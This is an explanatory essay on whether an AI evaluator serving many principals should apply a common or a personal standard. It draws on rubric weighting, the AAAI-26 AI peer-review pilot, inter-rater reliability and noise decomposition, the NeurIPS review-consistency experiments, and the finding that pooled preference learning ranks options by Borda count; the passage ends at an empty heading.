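# Should one AI evaluator that serves many principals apply a common standard or a personal one?

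## What does it mean for one AI evaluator to serve many principals?

An AI evaluator is an AI system that scores, ranks, labels or flags work or behavior for someone else. Teachers use such systems to grade assignments, employers to rank job applicants, online platforms to find posts that break their rules, and AI companies to score the output of other models. The evaluator's principal is the person or organization on whose behalf it judges. The evaluated party is the person, organization or AI system whose work it judges.

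An AI evaluator can work for thousands of principals at once, while a human examiner can work for only a few. Those principals will not all agree about what is good enough, so whoever runs the evaluator has to choose between one common standard and a personal standard for each principal. A principal can write down a personal standard, as some clients of content classifiers do when they supply their own policy, or the evaluator can infer it from the principal's past judgments.

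Many of today's evaluators are AI judges, language models that a developer has prompted or trained to evaluate text. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge". *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) lists peer review, student grading, content moderation and hiring among the proposed uses. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines such a judge as a function that takes one or more items and an "evaluation context", and returns a score, a label, a ranking or a written rationale. The context may hold instructions, criteria, worked examples or earlier exchanges. It can also carry a principal's standard, so the same model may give a different verdict on the same item when the context changes. The context often contains a rubric, which is a written list of criteria for scoring each item.

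A reward model is an evaluator that scores outputs as people would. Developers use the scores to train a second model or to pick the best of several outputs. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called CycleResearcher, in which one model imitates the scores of human reviewers and its scores are used to train another model to write research papers. The evaluated party in this case is an AI system, and it learns whatever standard the reviewing model applies.

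### Criteria, weights and threshold

A standard has three parts. The criteria are the qualities the evaluator looks at, the weights are how much each one counts, and the threshold is the score at which the verdict changes from no to yes. In *The Logic and Methodology of Checklists*, the evaluation theorist Michael Scriven (2000) describes the usual way of combining criteria and weights, which is to multiply the score on each criterion by its weight and add up the products.

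For example, a bank, a game studio and a research group might all build on the same open-source code library. A programmer proposes a change that makes the library much faster, and each organization asks the same AI reviewer whether to accept the change into its own copy. The organizations agree on what a bug is but differ on how much speed, documentation and risk matter. The reviewer gives the change 9 out of 10 for correctness, 9 for speed, 4 for documentation and 5 for safety, where a high safety score means a low risk of disrupting other systems.

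| | Correctness | Speed | Documentation | Safety | Total | Threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the change | 9 | 9 | 4 | 5 | | | |
| Bank's weights | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 6.8 | 7.5 | Reject |
| Game studio's weights | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 8.1 | 7.0 | Accept |
| Research group's weights | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 6.6 | 6.0 | Accept |

The bank's total, for example, is 0.4 × 9 + 0.1 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 6.8. That is higher than the research group's total, yet the bank rejects the change and the research group accepts it, because the bank's threshold is 1.5 points higher.

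Each part of the standard can be common while the others stay personal. If the reviewer gives all four criteria equal weight for everyone, as Scriven recommends unless there is overwhelming evidence for something else, the total is 6.75 for all three clients. If they keep their own thresholds, the studio now rejects a change it would have wanted, because equal weights understate how much it cares about speed. If the clients instead keep their own weights and share a threshold of 7, the studio accepts the change, but the research group rejects it even though it was good enough for the group's purposes. If both the weights and the threshold of 7 are shared, the result depends on how the weights are set. With equal weights, nobody accepts, but with the average of the three clients' weights, the total is 7.17 and everybody accepts, including the bank. An instruction to "apply a common standard"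 is therefore incomplete, because somebody still has to choose the standard, and that choice can decide the verdict.

The weighted sum is a simplification. Scriven himself calls the procedure invalid, partly because the importance of a criterion often changes along its range. Reaching a basic level may matter a great deal, while further improvement matters very little. A bank, for example, would be unlikely to accept software that loses deposits, however fast it is. A more realistic reviewer would set a minimum for correctness before adding up the scores, and that minimum could also be common or personal.

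Criteria can differ too. The studio might add one that the other two don't need, such as smooth performance on old game consoles. Using wristwatches as his example, Scriven separates a core list of what makes a good watch (accuracy, a readable dial, durability and so on) from "personal criteria of merit" such as price, looks or prestige. He notes that the magazine *Consumer Reports* judges products only by the core list and leaves the rest to the reader. That division works when readers weigh their personal criteria and decide for themselves, but a client who wants a plain accept or reject has left that to the evaluator. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of recommended practices for AI judges, advises users to document their criteria and to consider whether criteria drawn up in one setting still apply in another.

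Evaluators who share a rubric can still apply different thresholds. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026), experts scored about 300 product ideas on one detailed rubric, and some were far stricter than others, especially on user need and market size. AI models also differ in strictness. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six AI reviewers rated the same 150 papers, each bearing a "No AI" statement. Three of them gave 96 to 99% of the papers a "weak accept" or better, while two others did so for only 7 to 17%. An organization that chooses one of these models is therefore also choosing a threshold, even if it doesn't mean to. The models also disagreed about which papers were better.

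### One reviewer for a whole conference

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) piloted a single AI reviewer at its 2026 conference, AAAI-26, which drew more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before. In announcing the pilot, AAAI (2025) promised that the AI would not replace human reviewers, give numerical ratings or decide which papers to accept. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review received one clearly labeled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The system wrote all the AI reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar per paper.

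The reviewer was OpenAI's GPT-5 model, working through a fixed series of prompts that was the same for every paper. Five stages took one criterion each:

- story: whether the problem makes sense and the evidence supports the main claim
- presentation: whether a researcher can follow the paper
- evaluations: whether the comparisons, data and statistics are adequate
- correctness: whether the equations, proofs and algorithms hold up
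- significance: how the work compares with published research

The model could run code when checking evaluations and correctness, and search the web when judging significance. It then drafted a review, criticized the draft for unsupported claims, and revised it. A second model screened the finished reviews for problems such as offensive language or clues to an author's identity, and people inspected the reviews it flagged.

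The pilot therefore used common criteria and let people set the threshold. Senior committee members and area chairs, who recommend which papers to accept, read the AI review alongside the human ones and decided how much each point should count. AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) answers the question of who is responsible when an AI review is wrong by stating that humans make all the decisions. Formally, the evaluator had a single principal, AAAI, though the readers of its reviews came from fields as far apart as game theory and robotics.

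Even AAAI does not apply one standard to every paper. In the call for papers for its 2027 conference, which continues the pilot, AAAI promises the same criteria and process for every main-track paper but a different rubric for the special tracks. On the track for AI with social impact, it asks reviewers to consider how well a technique fits a socially important problem, not just whether the technique is new.

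After the reviews came out, Biswas and colleagues surveyed authors, reviewers and chairs. The 5,834 responses, about 2,000 on AI reviews and the rest on human reviews, used a five-point scale from −2 to 2. Respondents rated AI reviews better than human reviews on six of nine criteria, with the largest differences in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). They also found AI reviews more likely to overemphasize minor issues, contain technical errors and make unhelpful suggestions. Overall, 53.9% judged the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not, though only 13.8% of reviewers and chairs said an AI review had changed their view of a paper. Participation was voluntary, so the sample may lean toward people with strong opinions.

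The written comments are more relevant to the choice of standard. Some respondents praised the AI reviews as more consistent and objective than human ones, while others complained that they misjudged novelty and significance or showed a shallow grasp of the research field. A separate test fits that pattern. Biswas and colleagues planted errors in papers from the previous year's conference, and the system caught 76% of the correctness errors in its final reviews but only 45% of the errors concerning significance. I wouldn't blame the common prompts for this gap, because significance may simply be harder to judge and the pilot had no field-specific prompts for comparison.

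Researchers also disagree about how AI reviews compare with human ones. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) call AAAI-26 the largest deployment of AI reviews to date. In their own experiments, they found AI reviews better than those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. In *Is AI review better than human review?*, Li (2026) objects that King and Worthington used ChatGPT as a judge and that the editors they consulted did not read the papers as closely as a reviewer would.

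### Whose interests are at stake

Principals want the verdicts they would have reached themselves with enough time and attention, but much of what they want is never written down. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of software developers, reports that AI reviewers can give wrong feedback because they lack unwritten knowledge of the project. One remedy it covers is adding a team's expectations to reusable instructions.

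Evaluated parties want to know what the evaluator will require of them, and want to be treated the same as others who did the same work. They also have to do the work of responding to it. Li points out that authors at AAAI-26 did not have to rebut the AI review point by point, which journals commonly require, and says that answering an AI review with more than 30 bullet points is painful to imagine. Evaluated parties have more reason to worry when many principals rely on the same evaluator, known as monoculture, because an error that would have led one employer to reject an applicant may lead all of them to do so.

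The public has a stake because evaluators settle the meaning of words that people argue about, such as "hate speech" or "qualified". Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that if a model imposes a single reading, the power to define a contested term passes from people who must justify themselves in public to the companies that build and deploy the model. They also see a danger in giving each user a different reading, because people go on using the same word and believe that they agree while meaning different things by it.

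One argument for a common standard is that the work is the same whichever client asks about it, so a bug in the code change is a bug for all three clients. Two people who hand in equally good work also have a claim to the same answer, and they can prepare for one published standard far more easily than for a thousand private ones. Outsiders can test one standard for errors and bias. A principal's personal standard may contain prejudice or carelessness, which a faithful evaluator would repeat across many evaluations.

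The main argument for personal standards is that the bank will bear the loss if the change breaks its payment system, so the bank should decide how much risk to take. A common standard would not be neutral between the three clients, since any set of weights favors somebody. A pooled standard can also fit individuals badly. Hirota and colleagues compared an AI judge given only the rubric, one also given other experts' scores, and one given past scores from the expert it was trying to match. On most dimensions and at most model sizes, the judge given the expert's own scores came closest to that expert, while the judge given pooled scores reproduced an average that did not fully represent anyone. But they measured agreement with the expert, and an expert can be consistently wrong about which products will sell.

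## When principals disagree, how much is error and how much is a real difference of standard?

Suppose the bank rejects a change to the code library and the game studio accepts it. The bank may care more about risk, in which case an evaluator that applied the studio's standard would give the bank wrong answers. But the bank's engineer may also have misread the change, and an evaluator that learned from that verdict would repeat the mistake. Real differences are a reason to give principals personal standards, but error is a reason to pool their judgments into a common one, because mistakes in different directions tend to cancel out in an average.

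An error, in this sense, is a verdict that the principal would withdraw after a careful second look at the facts, without any change in what it cares about. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) similarly separates differences in how raters interpret the criteria from "label noise", where inattention, fatigue or unclear instructions lead raters to report something other than their true judgment. Most disagreements among a group of principals will combine error with real differences of standard, so whoever runs the evaluator has to measure the two separately, which the usual agreement statistics don't do.

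### How much raters agree

Researchers call the degree to which different raters give the same items the same judgments inter-rater reliability. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two raters agree, but raters who lean heavily toward one answer will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

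κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

For example, two employers each reject 80 of the same 100 job applicants, and they make the same decision on 80 of them. If they had decided independently, they would both have rejected 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of applicants and both have accepted 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance agreement is 68%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. This is probably closer to how the applicants would see it than "80% agreement", because each employer accepted 20 people and only 10 of them were the same.

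Kappa depends on how lopsided the verdicts are. If the employers had each rejected half the applicants and still agreed on 80%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.6. If they had each rejected 95% and agreed on 90%, kappa would be slightly below zero. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures in language research, James (2026) calls this the "kappa paradox" and warns that agreement scores from different tasks are not always comparable. Reporting kappa and the raw percentage together is safest.

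Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation are also common measures. Alpha is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of raters and can count a near miss on a scale as a smaller disagreement than a wide one. It also works when some scores are missing, which matters when principals have judged only some of the same items. The intraclass correlation, used for numerical scores, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items. One version ignores constant differences in strictness, and another counts them as disagreement. If the bank always scores two points below the studio, the first version shows perfect agreement, even though a shared threshold would affect the two clients very differently.

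None of these numbers shows why raters disagree. The two employers with a kappa of 0.375 may have different priorities, or they may share priorities and have rated carelessly.

### Three sources of disagreement

Generalizability theory, a statistical framework that the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963, divides the variation in a set of scores among its sources. For raters who score the same items more than once, a simple version is:

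score = overall average + item + severity + rater-by-item difference + occasion

The item term is how far an item's average rating across all raters is above or below the overall average. Severity is how strict or lenient a rater is across all items. The rater-by-item difference is a rater's stable tendency to like a particular item more or less than their severity would predict. The occasion term is whatever changes when the same rater judges the same item again.

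*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) distinguishes level noise, pattern noise and occasion noise. Its example is two judges in one courthouse sentencing the same ten defendants. One judge is tougher on average, which is level noise. The judges would also rank the ten cases differently, perhaps because one of them is harder on repeat offenders, which is pattern noise. Each might also pass a different sentence when tired, which is occasion noise. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024) gives the book's equation, system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise², in which occasion noise is part of pattern noise. Choosing between common and personal standards requires separating occasion noise from the rest of pattern noise.

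Distinguishing error from a real difference of standard takes repeat judgments. Suppose the bank, the studio and the research group each give the same four code changes scores out of 10, then score them again a month later without looking at their first answers. Each cell below gives the first score and then the second.

| | Speed-up | New option | Bug fix | Rewrite | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
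| Bank | 3, 3 | 3, 5 | 7, 7 | 6, 6 | 5 |
| Game studio | 9, 9 | 5, 3 | 9, 9 | 6, 6 | 7 |
| Research group | 6, 6 | 4, 4 | 8, 8 | 4, 8 | 6 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 6 |

The bank is one point stricter than average. The speed-up averages 6, so strictness alone would lead the bank to give it a 5, but in the first round the bank gave it a 3. The research group is neither strict nor lenient, so it should have given the rewrite a 6, but it gave a 4. Both scores were two points lower than expected, and nobody who saw only the first round could tell that they had different causes. In the second round the bank gave the speed-up another 3, so its objection is a lasting one. The research group raised its score for the rewrite to 8, which shows that it hasn't made up its mind.

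The same comparison gives the size of each source:

- Occasion: square the difference between the two scores in each cell, halve it because both scores vary, and average over the 12 cells. The result is a variance of 1.0.
- Rater-by-item: subtract the expected score from the average of each cell and square what is left. The squares add up to 12. Dividing by 6, which is (3 − 1) × (4 − 1), gives 2.0. Half of the occasion variance survives in an average of two scores, so subtract 0.5 to get 1.5.
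- Severity and items: similar corrections give 0.5 for severity and 2.0 for the items themselves.

The four variances add up to 5.0, so the intraclass correlation for a single score is 2.0 / 5.0 = 0.4. It would still be 0.4 whether the remaining 3.0 came entirely from carelessness or entirely from a difference of standard. With only one round of scores, one could estimate the sum of the rater-by-item and occasion variances, but not each separately.

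Severity corresponds roughly to a principal's threshold, and stable rater-by-item differences correspond to the principal's criteria and weights. Both can justify a personal standard, but occasion variance can't, since the bank would not want an evaluator to reproduce the way fatigue changes its engineer's ratings.

*Noise* counts all three as unwanted, which makes sense for a court, because a sentence should not depend on which judge hears the case. But the bank and the studio are separate organizations deciding what goes into their own software, and nobody is wronged merely because they decide differently. Sibony and Sunstein themselves write that pattern noise, often the largest of the three, "reflects the values, preferences, and tastes of individuals". That fairly describes what a personal standard is meant to capture for independent principals.

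A stable judgment can still be wrong, as when the bank's engineer rejects the speed-up twice because of a bug that someone fixed years ago. Nor is a change of judgment always a mistake. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) models each human rater as having a stable set of options they would accept as reasonable. A rater who finds two options equally acceptable but can choose only one could easily choose differently next time, without having erred either time. Raters who remember their first answers will also look more consistent than they are.

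Too few studies have annotators judge the same items twice. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. One annotator's first and second scores correlated at only 0.58, and the other's at only 0.42. Their second scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, so each annotator's second scores agreed better with the other's than with their own first scores. In the first round, different annotators' scores had been almost unrelated. The 250 texts included some on which annotators had differed widely, which would have lowered the first-round figures. Even so, an evaluator that had learned a personal standard from each annotator's first scores would have learned a great deal that the annotator did not stand by.

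### Two committees for the same papers

Two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, offer some of the best evidence on how much expert judgments depend on who makes them. In 2014 the program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, chose about 10% of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each one to two independent committees. They divided the reviewers between the committees at random and split the area chairs by hand so that both committees covered the same fields. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the results for the 166 papers that completed the process. The committees agreed on 123 papers, accepting 22 and rejecting 101, and disagreed on the other 43 (26%). Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

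*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They assigned two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers to a random 10% of papers, then randomly divided these people between two copies of each paper. The committees did not know about the experiment, but the submitting authors did and had to answer two sets of reviews. The committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers (23.0%), compared with the 35.1% expected from random decisions at the same acceptance rate. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%.

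Cohen's kappa is 0.33 for the 2014 committees and 0.34 for the 2021 committees, slightly lower than for the two employers above. Annual submissions grew more than fivefold between those years, with no clear effect on consistency. More recent data suggest that little has changed. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used public scores from ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, to simulate second committees for 2017 to 2025. It estimated that the two committees would split on 20 to 25% of decisions, with no robust trend. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because the method gave 21.9% with four reviewers per committee, while the comparable figure from the 2021 experiment was 26.6%.

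To find the source of the disagreement, Cortes and Lawrence also estimated how strict each reviewer was, which they could do because many reviewers had scored several papers. They then divided the variance of the scores into three parts: 1.28 came from quality that all reviewers could see, 0.24 from reviewers' severity, and 1.27 from individual reviewers' opinions of particular papers. Severity was therefore a minor problem, and the chairs could correct for it by adjusting the scores. After that correction, about half of the remaining variance came from opinions that other reviewers did not share.

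Cortes and Lawrence call this part subjective, and note that reviewers judge papers by criteria such as novelty as well as rigor. Reviewers who see the same strengths and weaknesses may also weigh them differently. But no reviewer scored the same paper twice, so the 1.27 mixes lasting differences of view with hasty reading and bad days in unknown proportions.

Research on grant applications has the same limitation. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found moderate reliability, with average intraclass correlations between 0.50 and 0.65. It also measured how far each reviewer's score lay from the application's average. Only 3.1% of the variation in this distance came from reviewers who were habitually far from their colleagues, while 24.1% came from some applications dividing reviewers more than others.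 Another 55.2% was unexplained and could include both stable reactions to particular applications and plain inconsistency. The small share from habitual outliers suggests that replacing a few eccentric reviewers would not reduce disagreement much.

After the decisions were out, the 2021 chairs let area chairs and senior area chairs of the split papers read the other committee's reviews and asked for their feedback, which they received on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the responses, the respondent said that the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45%, they stood by the original decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. The written feedback described real disagreements about a paper's value, and also cases in which one committee had found a wrong proof, a flawed method or closely related earlier work that the other had missed.

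The answers suggest that plain error was not the main reason for the splits, although chairs may be reluctant to admit mistakes, and those who replied may have been the more diligent ones. Borderline papers seem to matter more. Area chairs had marked some recommendations that could easily move up or down, and when Beygelzimer and colleagues counted such near misses as agreement, the rate of split decisions fell from 23.0% to 16.0%. A small change in score can move a borderline paper across the threshold, whether or not the chairs' standards differ.

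An AI reviewer that checked every paper for the missed proofs and missed prior work, on behalf of every committee, could prevent some split decisions without imposing anyone's taste on anyone else. But agreement in itself is a poor goal. Cortes and Lawrence note that two committees that chose papers by the number of references would be consistent and wrong. They also followed the papers accepted in 2014 for seven years and found no significant correlation between review scores and later citations, although among rejected papers the scores did predict citations.

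### Do guidelines remove error or hide real differences?

Organizations that want raters to agree usually give them detailed instructions. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two aims for annotation instructions. Descriptive annotation encourages raters to give their own views, so the labels work like a survey of beliefs. This would suit a researcher studying what different groups find offensive. Prescriptive annotation asks every rater to apply the one belief set out in the guidelines, as a platform enforcing its own rules would want.

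To show the contrast, they randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20 and asked everyone to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Group | Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
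| Control | The prescriptive question, with a short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two raters. It was low in the descriptive and control groups, despite agreement of more than 70%, because the labels were so lopsided that chance alone would have produced about two thirds agreement.

The guidelines reduced disagreement, and they almost certainly did more than remove error. The descriptive group reported personal feelings, so two members could give different answers and both be correct. Carelessness must have caused some of that group's 26% disagreement, but it cannot explain most of it if the prescriptive group, which disagreed only about 6% of the time, was about as careful. This inference is uncertain because clear rules also make hard posts easier to decide, and nobody labeled the posts twice. Still, the three groups were randomly assigned,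 so they likely held similar beliefs about hate speech. The prescriptive group probably had just as many private disagreements and set them aside for the task.

Whether guidelines should override raters' personal standards depends on whose standard the raters were supposed to apply. If a platform hires 20 people to enforce its policy, the platform is the principal, and a rater who follows personal feelings over the policy is making an error. If the same 20 people are choosing what to see in their own feeds, each of them is a principal, and shared guidelines would replace 20 standards with one. The same label can be an error in the first case and correct in the second, so no one can use statistics to separate errors from real differences without first deciding who the principals are.

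The control group, which was given only a one-sentence definition of hate speech, agreed no better than people who had been asked how they felt, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts divided them. Röttger and colleagues infer that raters with little guidance fall back on their own views. A brief definition may therefore not be enough to establish a common standard, since two principals who approve the same definition and ask an evaluator to remove "hate speech" may still want different posts removed.

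Longer definitions have to settle questions on which principals may legitimately differ. *Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022) lists five, including which groups the definition protects, whether insults against a socially dominant group count, and whether it matters who is speaking. Khurana and colleagues note that a system supporting Belgian law would treat language as a basis for a protected group, while one supporting Dutch law would not. If Dutch raters followed guidelines written for Belgium, they would agree more with Belgian raters but misapply Dutch law. Khurana and colleagues argue that clear criteria can confine disagreement to borderline cases but cannot remove it, since even courts struggle to interpret hate speech consistently.

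Guidelines also fail sometimes. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026), 24 linguistics students labeled sentences from TED talks according to whether they expressed emotion, judged people's behavior or evaluated things. The students trained for a semester, had written guidelines and worked in two rounds, but did not reach high agreement. Most were not native English speakers, and the categories are hard to tell apart, so their disagreement may be error that more training would reduce. It is easier to write rules for a yes-or-no question about hate speech.

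Researchers can ask raters to reconsider their labels instead of instructing them more firmly. *VariErr NLI* (2024) did this with a task in which annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labeled 500 items and explained their labels, giving 1,933 explanations. In a second round, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses these self-assessments to define individual error as a label whose reasoning the annotator later rejects. This comes close to separating principals' errors from real differences of standard, because it tests people against their own standard instead of the majority's.

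Some disagreement disappeared in the second round, but much remained. Items had an average of 1.50 different labels that the annotators who gave them still endorsed, and 1.28 whose explanations also convinced the other annotators. The items came from a collection already known for disagreement, so these numbers would be lower for ordinary text. Peer validation can also exclude a sincere and stable view because it fails to convince three colleagues. An operator who learned standards only from peer-approved judgments would therefore be building a common standard again, perhaps without noticing.

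### How far people agree about AI outputs

People who judge the output of AI systems disagree about as much as conference committees do. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) introduces UPHELD, a collection of conversations by professional script writers for which AI models also wrote possible next replies. Five annotators rated how similar each AI reply was to the human one in content and style, and whether it was a reasonable way to continue, producing 30,715 sets of five ratings. The annotators had detailed written instructions, refined in two paid pilot studies, but their average kappa was only 0.33, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the data points.

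Subasic and colleagues then compared AI judges with the most common human score. A judge using a five-point scale matched that score at a rate of 0.34 when only two of the five annotators had given it, 0.38 when three or four had, and 0.63 when all five had. For a judge that answered yes or no, the rates were 0.76, 0.80 and 0.93. Asking the judges to explain their answers made little difference.

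Subasic and colleagues read human disagreement as a sign that an item is difficult, but it could also mean that the annotators wanted different things. When two people give a reply a 4 and the other three give it a 1, a 2 and a 5, a judge that answers 2 misses the most common score but matches one annotator exactly. Different standards can't explain every mismatch, however, because the five-point judge missed the human score more than a third of the time even when all five people agreed on it.

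AI judges seem to have much less occasion noise than people. In *The Stability Trap* (2026), AI judges that checked whether a system had followed its instructions gave the same yes-or-no verdict more than 99% of the time on repeated runs. Small models were the exception, with agreement as low as 88.6% on an instruction that combined several conditions. The judges' stated reasons varied much more than their verdicts. Consistent verdicts can also be wrong, since a judge could repeat the same mistake on every run.

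If an AI judge hardly varies, its disagreement with a principal comes mostly from a difference in standard, a mistake the judge makes every time, and the principal's own inconsistency. The principal's inconsistency is the easiest of these to measure, but UPHELD collected only one round of ratings, so its annotators' inconsistency is unknown. Sending 1% of the replies back to the same five annotators would have added about 1,500 judgments to the more than 150,000 collected, and would have given a first estimate of how much of the disagreement the annotators would repeat.

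## What is lost when principals who disagree are given one standard?

Principals who have corrected their mistakes will still disagree about some items. An operator who wants a common standard has to settle those disagreements. The simplest way is a majority label, which keeps the verdict that most raters gave and discards the rest. A mean score takes every rater into account, but it assumes that a 9 from one rater means the same as a 9 from another. Developers of reward models mostly use pooled comparisons instead. Raters repeatedly pick the better of two outputs, and the developer fits a single set of scores to everybody's choices.

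The usual tool for this is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each output a score u and assumes that a rater will prefer output a to output b with probability

P(a over b) = exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b)))

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises that chance to 73%. The developer looks for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. The formula doesn't include who made each choice, so two principals who firmly disagree look the same as one principal who can't decide.

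Suppose seven game studios and three banks share an AI reviewer, which must choose one of three versions of a code change for all of them. The table shows how much each version is worth to each client, from 0 to 10.

| | Fast version | Careful version | Minimal version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 7 studios | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Each of the 3 banks | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Average | 4.9 | 6.9 | 2.3 |

The careful version has the highest average score, so a reviewer that uses the mean would pick it, as long as the clients report their values honestly. Compared with the fast version, it gives each studio one point less and each bank nine points more. A majority vote would pick the fast version, which seven of the ten clients like best. In pairwise comparisons, 70% of clients choose fast over careful, 70% choose fast over minimal, and all of them choose careful over minimal. Fitting the Bradley-Terry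 model to these pooled choices gives scores of about 1.82 for fast, 1.66 for careful and 0 for minimal, so the reviewer picks the fast version, which is worth nothing to the banks.

### Pooled comparisons work like an election

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a model trained on pooled comparisons ranks options by a voting rule called the Borda count. An option's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to each other option, averaged over those other options. In the example it is (0.7 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.70 for fast, (0.3 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.65 for careful and (0.3 + 0) / 2 = 0.15 for minimal. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each option any score.

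*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that ranking options by the model's scores is the same as ranking them by actual average win rate, which is the Borda count. At the best fit, the model's predicted average win rate for each option must equal the actual one, because otherwise moving that option's score up or down would improve the fit. An option with a higher score always has a higher predicted win rate, so it also has a higher actual win rate.

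The Borda count does not measure how much a client cares. Suppose the banks had valued the three versions at 2, 4 and 3 instead of 0, 9 and 3. Every comparison would come out the same, but the fast version would now have the higher average, 5.5 against 5.4 for the careful one. No method that uses only the comparisons can get both cases right, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so pooled feedback trains the chatbot to mention it less. This makes things slightly better for the majority and much worse for students who need the money.

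*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) points out that many comparisons from one user would reveal how strong that user's preferences are, because people choose less consistently between options they value about equally. Unlabeled comparisons from a mixed group of users don't reveal this. An operator should therefore record which principal made each comparison, even if the plan is to build a common standard.

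The result can also depend on irrelevant options. If someone adds a second minimal version that differs only in its variable names, the fast version still scores 0.70, but the careful one rises to (0.3 + 1.0 + 1.0) / 3 = 0.77 and wins, even though no client has changed its preferences. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-duplicates are common when an AI model generates the candidates. They also note that the Borda count tends to favor options that few people strongly object to, which critics say rewards blandness. The studios could prevent the reversal by pretending to prefer the minimal versions to the careful one, and Siththaranjan and colleagues list this incentive to misreport among the method's dangers.

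Some developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the model. Halpern and colleagues show that this produces a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. In the example, the fast version wins all its contests however many duplicates there are, and the banks have no influence.

A real reward model scores outputs by their features rather than individually, because it has to judge outputs that nobody has compared. The simplest such models add up weighted features, much as a rubric adds up weighted criteria. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports that even when every rater prefers a to b, the best-fitting model of this kind may give b the higher score. A common standard of this form can therefore misrank outputs for everyone, not just for a minority.

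Pooling works well when the differences between raters are random. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled comparisons rank options by average value if each rater's departure from the average is independent noise with the same distribution for every option. Careless errors may roughly fit this condition, but a lasting split between studios and banks doesn't, because it affects some options much more than others.

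They also tested the effect of training a reward model on two standards at once. Their data came from Anthropic, which had asked raters to choose the more helpful response in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. They trained one reward model on the helpfulness comparisons, one on the harmlessness comparisons, and one on both. They then gave each model pairs of responses to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

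| Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

A principal concerned mainly with safety would have good reason to reject the compromise in the combined model, which preferred the harmful response almost seven times as often as the model trained on harmlessness alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained models that predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. The range was wide where the two standards conflicted, although the models had no information that there were two. Judging each response by the low end of its range cut the rate of harmful choices from 32.1% to 13.4% in one version, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. An operator who keeps a common standard could use such ranges to find the items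 where that standard hides a disagreement.

### The break-even point

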